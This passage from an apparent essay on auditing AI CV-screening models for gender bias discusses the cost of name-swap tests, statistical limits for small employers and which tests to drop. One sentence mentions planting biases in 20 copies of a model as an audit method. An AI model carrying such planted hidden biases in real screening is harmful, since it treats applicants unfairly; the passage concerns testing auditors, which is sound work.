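A small employer might object that it has no statistician, no access to the model's internals and little influence over its vendor. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that thorough reporting takes time and could be hard for smaller organisations. Expensive duties might also drive employers back to human screening that nobody audits. Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment showed that human employers can be biased too.

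The model calls are cheap. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, assumes an average price of half a cent per call. At that price, the 16,000 calls for the name swaps in the model report would cost $80. CVs are longer than questions about brands, so each call would cost more, but even at ten times the price the total would be $800. Preparing the CVs and interpreting the results would probably cost more than the calls.

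A small employer may also have too few applicants to measure a gap precisely, and money won't solve that. With 100 male and 100 female applicants and the same interview rates as in the model report, the 90% interval for the gap would run from about −7 to 11 percentage points. The employer could pool its data with other customers', but this might hide a disparity in its own jobs. Name swaps don't depend on how many people apply, so a small employer can still learn something from them, although they won't reveal every proxy.

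A small company that can't do every test should drop the internal search first. Planting biases in 20 copies of a model takes expertise that few employers have, and a vendor could do it once for all its customers. The employer can still set a tolerance, swap names in its real prompt, record the model version and offer human review. If it can't do even that, it shouldn't let the model reject applicants without a person reading their CVs.
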